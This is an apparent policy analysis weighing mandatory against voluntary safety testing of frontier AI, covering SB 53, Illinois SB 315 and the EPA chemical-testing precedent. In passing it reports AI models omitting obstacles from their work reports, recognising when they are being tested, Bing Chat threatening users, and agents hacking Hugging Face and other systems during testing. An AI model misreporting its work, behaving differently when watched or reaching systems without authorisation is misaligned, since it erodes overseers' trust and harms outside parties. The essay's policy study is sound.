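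Outsiders also can't easily tell what standard OpenAI applies. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model, which found that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting, then released GPT-6.2 Astra with a related weakness. The new model may still be much more honest than the shelved one, since the report compares it with GPT-6 Astra. A published pass mark would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times.

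### Enforcing a promise in court

Defenders of voluntary testing say that even if a company behaves worse than OpenAI did, its public promises have some legal force, whether or not a statute requires the company to make them.

One route is for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to bring a deception case, as Londono suggested. Broadly, the FTC would have to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the claim mattered to their decisions. Suppose a developer advertises that an independent auditor checks its safety controls but has never hired one. The FTC wouldn't have to show that the developer's model was dangerous. This avoids the problem the EPA had with findings of risk, and it is why Londono thinks the government has found a way to enforce a policy of self-regulation.

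However, the FTC can hold a company only to what it said, so a company can avoid this kind of enforcement by promising nothing about testing. If the FTC enforced testing promises strictly, lawyers would presumably advise their clients to promise less.

The other route is a negligence suit. Someone harmed by a model would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often consider industry practice when deciding what care is reasonable, though they don't have to treat following it as sufficient. If the leading developers all hire auditors, a developer that hires none may find it harder to defend itself, even if it never signed the Joint Commitment. Londono adds that audit records would help a court distinguish recklessness from a true accident or a risk that nobody in the industry had spotted.

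Negligence law applies only after someone has been hurt, so it encourages testing through the threat of damages. That threat may be enough for ordinary harms, but it is less convincing for very large ones, because a company can't pay more than it has and the victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove which model the attackers used. Courts could also take years to settle what reasonable care means for a frontier developer.

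### Cato's unanswered questions

Londono supports the Joint Commitment, but he also sets out a number of questions that it leaves open:

- What happens if a new frontier developer appears and refuses to follow the standard?
- How will smaller companies get a say in rules that may eventually govern them?
- Who decides whether a company's internal controls are "robust"?
- Does a good audit protect a company from legal action by the government?
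- Would a company that fell short face only fines, or could the government use export controls to keep its models off the market?
- Would the FTC wait for a court's judgment or a settlement before the government imposed further sanctions?

Londono says that the companies' own duties are clear, which is hard to reconcile with his question about who defines "robust". His main worry, though, is that the document sets no limits on how officials may respond to a company that falls short. He thinks this gives them wide latitude to punish companies with little justification, and he cites the government's earlier treatment of Anthropic as a warning. This is a serious problem for a defence of voluntary testing that rests on restraining government. A statute could specify what a company has to do, what the penalty is and when a court can intervene, and a company that met its terms could cite them if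 officials wanted more.

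## The case for requiring tests before any finding

Some people want Congress to require tests of frontier models whether or not a regulator has found any of them dangerous. Their main argument is that a developer controls most of the evidence about its own model, so if its legal duties begin only once somebody has proved a risk, it can avoid them by not looking for proof.

### Why a developer might not look

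Suppose a test has a one in ten chance of revealing a serious danger in a developer's model. If the developer runs it, it pays for the work and risks giving a regulator grounds for restrictions, both of which it can avoid by not testing. The developer could still lose money if the model later hurts someone, but it may think such harm is unlikely or would be hard to trace to the model. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) gave chemical companies a similar incentive not to test, since they had to report alarming results but didn't have to look for any.

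The same incentive affects what companies write down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help someone who later sues them. The paper concludes that companies will tend to keep dangers out of their records unless the law requires documentation. Its AI example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft worked on a fix but never published a report on the cause.

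Lawsuits may not uncover the evidence either. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) found that claims about AI often fail before trial because the person suing can't get the company's records without evidence that only those records would provide. This weakens the argument that the threat of negligence suits would make developers careful.

Leading AI developers do test their models, so the argument about ignorance would be too strong if it implied that they avoid testing altogether. OpenAI ran the tests that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and it rated some of its own models as having reached its "Critical" cyber threshold. Developers also need to know what their models can do to sell them. But they choose which dangers to look for, how hard to look and what to publish, so we should probably expect gaps in the evidence rather than no evidence.

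A finding also depends on officials being willing to make one. According to Sanger, the week before President Trump signed the Joint Commitment, he was still calling reports of misbehaving AI agents a "HOAX" that his opponents were exploiting. A statute that required testing directly would apply whatever officials believed, although they could still enforce it weakly.

### Evidence first, restrictions later

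Casper and his co-authors were answering people who want policymakers to wait for good evidence of risk before making firm rules. One of them is Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that governments should make new rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He gave a decent example of a false alarm. Many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since had little effect on security threats.

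Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on packages is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 proposed measures include internal risk assessments, independent assessments and incident reports. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 fully required independent assessments.

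On this view, Congress could require developers to run tests and report the results before anyone knew which risks were real. Requiring a model to pass the tests before release would need more evidence, because it limits what the developer can do.

Casado's own standard also seems to require testing, since nobody can learn how much risk a model adds without taking measurements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats simulations and adversarial testing (trying to make a system fail) as evidence for policy even when nobody has yet observed harm. Casado could reply that voluntary research will supply the measurements, but that depends on developers allowing the research and publishing the results.

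Other critics would wait, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the view that regulation aimed at existential threats from AI should be "postponed to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". But waiting doesn't produce that knowledge by itself, and oversight may get harder in the meantime. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, says in CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it becomes more difficult as models become more powerful.

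### A defence of the higher bar

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend a higher standard of evidence in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson rather than to Casper and his co-authors, but they address the same disagreement.

They think a government intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has: it restricts activity because of harm that is expected but hasn't been demonstrated; it burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse; and it bypasses normal government processes, for example through an emergency order. A testing statute would have the first two features to some degree, since developers would pay for tests of dangers that might not exist, but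 not the third, because Congress would have debated and passed it.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning defences that work wherever an attack comes from. They would fund better security for hospitals and power grids, for instance, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic biological materials. They point out that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a dangerous capability gains little time. They also worry that governments would have to impose more and more restrictions to keep it off the market, and they ask supporters of intervention to say where they would stop.

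These are good arguments against relying on restrictions, but weak ones against testing. Hospitals can't prepare for what a new model can do until someone discovers it, and a few months' warning would help them. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary evaluation before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time if done well. They also list transparency and auditing requirements among the policies that both sides of the wider debate support. So their higher bar seems to apply mainly to limits on release. For those limits, Casper and his co-authors also accept that weak evidence can be a reason to wait.

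They disagree about what reporting leads to. Casper and his co-authors concede that information from process rules could lead to stricter rules later, but argue that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is a bit optimistic, because officials can also misread evidence or use it as a pretext.

### Why competitors may test too little

Even developers that want to know the risks may test less than they would like because they compete with each other. Suppose there are two developers, A and B. Thorough testing costs a developer 3 points in delay and lost sales. It also prevents accidents that would damage trust in the whole industry, which is worth 2 points to each of them. The numbers are invented, but they give these results:

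| | B tests thoroughly | B tests less |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A tests less** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B tests thoroughly, A gets 2 by testing less and 1 by testing thoroughly. If B tests less, A gets 0 by doing the same and loses 1 by testing thoroughly. A therefore does better by testing less whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0, although each would have got 1 if both had tested thoroughly. A penalty of more than 1 point for testing less would make thorough testing the better choice for each, whatever the other does.

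The problem arises because testing costs a developer 3 points, which is more than the 2 points it gains from its own tests but less than the 4 points the two developers gain together. If customers cared enough about safety to make a developer's own tests worth more than 3 points to it, the developer would test without being required to. This may be roughly what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults would have annoyed the people paying for it. The table better describes dangers to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

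There is some evidence of this pressure. In 2024 Transformer, a publication about AI policy, cited reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a sign that companies will break their promises when competition is intense. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that he said Anthropic would unilaterally give outside evaluators continuing access, but that the other parts of his plan needed coordination across the industry and with governments. We would expect roughly this from a company in A's position, though he may instead have asked for coordination because he thinks one company slowing down would achieve little.

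A public pledge can change a company's incentives if breaking it would do enough damage to the company's reputation. But outsiders would have to notice the breach first, which is hard when the company decides what to publish about its tests.

### Agents that broke out during testing

In 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their agents, the agents accessed other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By September Anthropic had revealed a hacking incident that CBS News described as the fourth of its kind. Sanger wrote that people had discovered virtually all of that year's cases of misbehaving agents after the fact. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that companies may not report such incidents. It cites two from May and June that came to light only later,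 including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

These incidents show that serious cyber risk from AI agents is no longer hypothetical, though they provide little evidence about biological weapons. Casado's 2024 criticism that the debate relied on "research questions and hypotheticals" had merit at the time, but it is now out of date for cyber risks.

For agents that hack, a regulator probably now has enough evidence to make a finding, so it does not need the power to order tests without one. Under a standard as modest as the one in the EHA case, it could cite real break-ins. But that evidence exists because outside organisations were hacked and the companies involved disclosed it. If the law still required a finding, the regulator might have to wait for another accident before it could order tests for the next kind of danger.

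A check at the moment of release would have come too late for any of these incidents. Requiring more tests could also cause more accidents if developers ran them without isolating the agents properly. A testing law would therefore have to cover the safety of the tests and start to apply while a model is still in development.

Some proposals would begin oversight before developers decide whether to release a model. Casper and colleagues would have developers register frontier systems with the government even if they never release them. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to give the government a closer look at how developers use AI to build new models. The drawbacks of earlier oversight are that officials would see more trade secrets and developers would have to report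 on models that never reach the public.

### Would a mandate freeze bad tests?

Many current tests are poor, and a law could keep developers running them after better ones exist. Casper and colleagues mention a systematic review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability. If Congress had written one of those benchmarks into a statute, developers could have complied for years without learning much about safety.

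Congress can require developers to assess certain dangers without prescribing the method. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends this approach for Britain. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* adds that even if current tests were worthless, the government could require developers to analyse their models and report what they found, because better rules will need that information. However, a developer can meet such a flexible requirement with a weak test unless somebody competent checks the work.

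### Would it favour large firms?

Large companies can bear a fixed testing cost more easily than small ones, so a mandate could protect the leading developers from new competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules that would favor it. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given $20 million to a political group campaigning for stricter oversight. The donation is consistent with Sacks's charge, and also with Anthropic sincerely believing that the risks are serious.

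The usual answer is to exempt small developers by setting a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Casper and colleagues admit that computing power is an imperfect guide to risk, but say that for a duty such as registration, the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This is less convincing for thorough testing, which costs much more. They also argue that a duty to do risk assessments would add little to the leading developers' costs, because those developers have already promised to do them. That may be true, but the argument doesn't apply to a new company that has promised nothing and has no testing team.

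A voluntary system can favour large firms too. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read the White House's unpublished framework were large, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A small company can at least read a published law and work out what it requires.

### Can the government do the work?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory reviews by the NSA. According to MeriTalk, he said on 17 November 2026 that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. He is right that clearances matter, because a tester without one can't compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, but the government could grant more of them.

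Gottheimer's point about capacity applies to the government as well. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. CAISI, with its small budget, can't easily compete with those companies for staff. So Gottheimer gives a good reason for the government to take part in testing, but not much reason to think it could do all the testing now.

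Requiring developers to run the tests and prove that they have complied could reduce the load on regulators. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes several such proposals, which all reason that developers know more about their models than regulators do. Such a scheme can work only for some rules, which the paper's main theorem identifies. The government would still need enough experts to notice a bad test.

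Removing the need for a finding would save the agency work. EPA had to build a record to defend each demand for testing in court. An agency that didn't have to do this could spend more of its time on the test results.

The government could also hire testers before it needs them. *Radical Optionality* recommends this because nobody knows what the most powerful future systems will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the federal government is good at this kind of work. But they admit that resilience, the policy they prefer, needs action from many more organisations, so weak government is at least as big a problem for their policy.

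An understaffed agency could still delay releases. Gottheimer's bill would limit the delay by letting a developer deploy its model if the government misses its review deadline, but the public might then get models that the NSA hadn't finished checking.

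## The case for voluntary testing backed by enforceable duties

Some people would leave the choice of tests to developers and outside testers, but would use the law to make their promises binding and open to checking. If a developer published a plan to test for biological risks and then skipped the tests, it would break the law, even if nobody had found its model dangerous. This middle position is appealing because officials can hold a company to its plan even if they don't know enough to write one themselves.

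The main reason for adding legal duties is that a voluntary scheme can't bind an unwilling developer. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* argues this while approving of the cyber tests in Trump's June order. The reason for letting companies choose the methods is uncertainty. Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may entrench policies that don't work, while regulating too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. "Trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, means that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims.

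### The test for foreign-investment agreements

The US government already has a standard for deciding whether it can rely on a company's promises. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can negotiate agreements to reduce those risks. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Roughly, this means that it must address the risk, and that officials must be able to establish whether the company has complied, keep checking, and seek a legal remedy if it hasn't.

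In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official applies this test to the Joint Commitment. The companies "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers of controls. According to the official, a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. "Will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. The document's firmest sentence commits the companies to the controls and audits but sets no deadline or penalty.

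The clauses differ in how well they do on the first two parts of the test:

| Clause | Would it reduce the risk? | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust controls that monitor capabilities and alignment | Yes, if the controls are good, but "robust" has no definition | Only with access to the company |
| Controls that stop models hacking other systems | Yes | A break-in would prove failure, but the absence of one wouldn't prove success |
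| Internal team that checks the controls | Only if managers act on what it finds | They could confirm that the team exists |
| Independent external auditor | Depends on what the auditor examines | They could confirm the hiring, but may never see the findings |
| Independent board committee | Only if it acts on bad reports | They could confirm who sits on it |
| Regular meetings about standards | Only if the companies adopt good ones | Yes, if the companies announce them |

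Because the document sets no common testing method, two companies could both pass audits that measured different things. The whole document also fails the other two parts of the test, because it gives no public body a right to keep checking and creates no penalty of its own. Enforcement would depend on general laws, such as those against deception.

The comparison is a little harsh, because CFIUS negotiates with legal authority. The White House had no federal testing law to rely on when it asked the companies to sign, so the soft wording may reflect weak leverage as much as poor drafting. State laws are a fairer subject for the test.

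### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows, no official has to find a model dangerous before the duties begin. The law covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must:

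- write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it defines dangerous capabilities, assesses them, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and takes all this into account when deciding whether to release a model;
- publish a report, before or at the same time as it releases a new model, that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part;
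- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

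SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

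SB 53 doesn't require any particular test before release. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes it as having "no rigid testing regime". A developer's duty to test comes only from its duty to follow its own framework. If the framework promises a biological test before every release, skipping the test is a violation. This resembles EPA's enforceable consent agreements, except that California doesn't have to agree to the developer's testing plan.

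The developer can also change the plan. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so it could presumably drop a test, release a model and explain why later. The report it publishes at release should at least show that the assessment is missing, if readers know to look for it.

### Incidents that SB 53 may miss

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (its trained parameters), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

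When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody appears to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably well below $1 billion. The law would therefore have required a report only if the incident fell under the deception clause, and OpenAI could argue that it didn't. The law was meant to supply evidence about AI risks, but it may not have required a report of that year's best-known example.

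Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

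Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53, which is consistent with the law not covering the incident, though Bonta may have preferred the stronger remedies available under other laws. The suit is a state version of the deception case that Londono wanted the FTC to bring, and it will help to show how far courts will hold companies to their safety promises.

### The Carnegie report

Ziosi and her co-authors published their report on SB 53 in November 2026, about a year after it passed. They call the law a critical first step and say California still needs to strengthen the organisations and methods for assessing models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI systems will fully automate AI research. The second recommendation relates to the problem with the incident definition. The report also treats some basic questions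 as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

The report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, so it is weak evidence that SB 53 has made any developer test more. It presents California as an experiment from which the federal government could learn. Some results should come soon, because the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on incidents from 1 January 2027. But these will be anonymised and aggregated, and the individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

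Some of the writers also have ties to the industry. Conrad Stosz works at Transluce, one of the evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic after working on the report.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois went further by requiring independent audits of frontier developers' compliance. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require such audits. The bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

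Much of the law follows SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It applies to large frontier developers, which MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes as companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report before deploying a new model. They also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

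The annual audit requirement is new. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause, which requires developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor therefore checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required. If a developer's framework requires a cyber test before each release, and the developer skipped it for one of four models, a competent audit should find the omission, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether the untested model was dangerous.

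LegiScan's summary of the law mentions no prescribed test. A yearly audit is also a poor check on individual releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a developer working at that pace could release several models between audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

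### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

How well an audit requirement works depends on the available auditors, and California passed two laws about them in 2026. According to Governor Gavin Newsom's description in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check AI models against state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

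Newsom describes both laws as regulating the assessors, and he mentions no duty on developers to hire one or to run a particular test before release. In November, his expert advisers recommended that the state make independent testing compulsory, which they would have had little reason to do if these laws already required it.

### Who writes the standard

People who want mandatory testing object that under these laws companies still write much of the standard by which the state judges them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a proposed federal framework, under which CAISI would develop missing test methods with the firms it was measuring.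 That proposal also left "severe risk" undefined, though several of its duties depended on the term. SB 53 defines its main terms, but its definition of an incident, though clear, leaves out too much.

Strict enforcement, like deception law, could lead developers to promise less. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to address ten topics, but a developer can address a topic briefly and in general terms.

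The best reply is that weak frameworks will at least be public, so legislators can compare them and raise the minimum. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is persuasive if legislators return to the subject, as they may in California. Newsom's advisers proposed that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the advisers would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

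Wiblin stresses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these are only recommendations, though the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. If the legislature adopted them, California would move most of the way to mandatory testing. Supporters of the middle position could see this as success, while opponents of mandates could see it as confirmation that disclosure rules lead to stricter ones.

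### What an audit can find

Critics who prefer voluntary testing object instead that audits of paperwork cost money and may never uncover a dangerous capability. Separate rules in several states could add to the cost. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, if one exists.

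Charnock and colleagues propose making assessments more useful by having evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, so that they can test controls directly and question staff. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is decent evidence that a small team with inside access can find real faults.

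A second assessment, after the Hugging Face break-in, was less complete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They acknowledge that evaluators would see trade secrets, might uncover legal problems and would take up employees' time.

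Both companies voluntarily gave the evaluators access, so these cases show what inspection can find when a company cooperates. An Illinois auditor might find much less if the developer hands over policies and test reports but no working systems. The law can require an annual audit, but the audit's value will depend heavily on what the auditor can access.

The revenue thresholds in both states spare small developers these costs, but they also exempt a company that has little revenue but enough investment to train a powerful model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that it might then need another law.

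## Can a regulator lawfully accept voluntary tests in place of required ones?

An agency that can require tests may still prefer voluntary ones, because it can usually reach an agreement faster than write a rule. EPA took this approach with chemicals in the early 1980s, although Congress had instructed it in the Toxic Substances Control Act to require tests by rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the AFL-CIO's Industrial Union Department sued. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1984), Kevin Duffy, a federal district judge in New York, ruled for them on the main point, holding that EPA could negotiate with companies about tests but couldn't let the negotiated tests replace a rule.

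If Congress passes a testing law for AI, the agency in charge will probably also prefer agreements. Whether it can act on that preference will depend on the law's wording.

### How EPA negotiated

When the Interagency Testing Committee designated a chemical for priority testing, EPA had twelve months to start a test rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. EPA did neither for the first 18 substances and argued that it owed the public only progress reports. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Costle* (1980), the Southern District of New York rejected that argument and ordered EPA to submit plans for starting the rules.

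From late 1981, EPA responded to some designations by negotiating. It described this timetable to Duffy, counting from the committee's designation:

1. In week 10, EPA holds a public meeting about the chemical.
2. In week 16, it holds a second meeting and announces its preliminary view on whether the chemical needs testing. If it does, staff start work on a test rule and invite companies to negotiate a voluntary programme at the same time.
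3. Between weeks 16 and 24, EPA's scientists meet company representatives informally.
4. By week 24, the two sides must have a preliminary agreement.
5. EPA then reviews the companies' study plans, publishes the acceptable ones for comment and makes a final decision.

EPA invited companies to negotiate only after deciding, at least provisionally, that a chemical needed testing. This made it hard to argue later that the agency had reached no view on whether testing was needed.

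The main dispute concerned four chemicals:

| Chemical | Designated | Effects the committee wanted tested |
|---|---|---|
| Benzyl butyl phthalate | November 1980 | Cancer, reproductive and environmental effects |
| 2-Chlorotoluene | May 1981 | Cancer, genetic damage, birth defects, and chronic, reproductive and environmental effects |
| 4-Chlorobenzotrifluoride | February 1982 | Chronic and environmental effects |
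| Formamide | May 1982 | Cancer, genetic damage and other chronic effects |

EPA accepted or tentatively accepted a voluntary programme for each of them within the twelve months. By the time of the ruling, it hadn't started a rule for any of them.

### EPA's two defences

EPA first argued that the court could not hear the case. TSCA allowed anyone to sue EPA to make it perform a nondiscretionary duty, but EPA said that issuing test rules was discretionary. Duffy agreed that EPA had to judge for itself whether a chemical met the conditions for testing. But he held that Congress had required EPA either to start making a rule or to explain why it would not.

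EPA's first defence was that its duty to write a rule had never begun, because it had made no formal findings about the four chemicals. Duffy called this "specious". He reasoned that EPA would not have negotiated for tests unless it believed more data were needed. The lack of a formal finding could not hide its "evident de facto findings of such a necessity", meaning conclusions it had reached in substance but not formally declared.

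EPA's second defence was that even if the conditions for a rule applied, one of them wasn't met. EPA had to write a rule only if testing was "necessary" to develop the missing data, and it said testing was no longer necessary because the companies had agreed to supply the data. Duffy replied that EPA had to look at the information available at the time. On EPA's reading, it would never have to start writing a rule, because it could always get companies to promise the data first.

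GAO had accepted EPA's reading two years earlier. GAO and Duffy disagreed about whether to judge if testing is necessary before or after a company promises to do it. Duffy seems to have the better argument, because a company that can drop its promise without penalty may never produce the data.

It is harder to say whether a regulator can accept tests that are already under way. EPA proposed a test rule for nitrobenzene in 1981 and withdrew the proposal in June 1984, saying that manufacturers and government programmes were already doing tests that should meet its needs. Duffy dismissed the claim about nitrobenzene as moot. He noted that the manufacturers had apparently begun testing before the committee designated the chemical, and that nobody alleged a hidden deal. He did not decide whether EPA had been right to withdraw the proposal.

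Duffy was much less patient with EPA's delay on chloromethane, chlorinated benzenes and 1,1,1-trichloroethane. Three or four years earlier, EPA had proposed rules for these chemicals, but it was waiting for industry's data instead of making the rules final, citing limited resources and higher priorities. Duffy held that EPA had delayed unreasonably and had, in effect, accepted voluntary testing again.

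His reasoning about de facto findings is incomplete. He showed that EPA thought testing was necessary, but he said little about how EPA had made the other finding TSCA required, which concerned either risk or quantity and exposure. An appeals court suggested an answer in 2006.

### What EPA gave up by not writing a rule

Duffy also objected that a final test rule brought other parts of TSCA into operation, and a voluntary agreement did not. He listed eight:

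| Subject | With a test rule | With a voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | EPA must promptly announce that it has received test data | EPA intended to publish results, but this part of the Act did not require it |
| New manufacture | Companies must submit test data before they start making the chemical | No such duty |
| Small producers | They must keep records and report to EPA | No equivalent |
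| Exports | The importing country's government receives notice that data are available | That government has to find out for itself |
| Sanctions | Penalties for failing to test | None |
| State and local programmes | The federal rule can override them | Nothing overrides them |
| Court review | An appeals court checks the rule for substantial evidence | Unclear whether a court can review the agreement |
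| Citizen suits | Members of the public can sue to enforce the rule | No rule to enforce |

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had joined the case on EPA's side, argued that other mechanisms served most of these purposes. Duffy answered that EPA couldn't replace a scheme Congress had designed with "haphazard and informal purported equivalents". He also thought some of the equivalents were weak. Even if a court could review an agreement under general administrative law, it would ask only whether EPA had acted arbitrarily, a much easier test for an agency to pass than the substantial evidence test.

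Companies also lost some benefits of a test rule, such as protection from conflicting state and local requirements, because a voluntary agreement left states free to act. Presumably most companies thought avoiding penalties was worth the loss.

Duffy then noted that the committee had designated 73 chemicals in the more than seven years since Congress passed TSCA, and EPA had not finished a single test rule. He concluded that Congress could not have intended this. This record is good evidence that EPA was not using the power Congress gave it, but it does not show whether the voluntary tests were any good. NRDC had not challenged their scientific basis, so Duffy did not have to consider it.

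### Turning agreements into rules

Duffy allowed negotiation, which he called preferable to "blind, often impractical, bureaucratic blundering", and NRDC did not object to it in principle. He gave the two sides 30 days to agree on a timetable for turning the existing voluntary programmes into binding rules. He expected this to be straightforward, since EPA said the agreements already contained test standards and deadlines.

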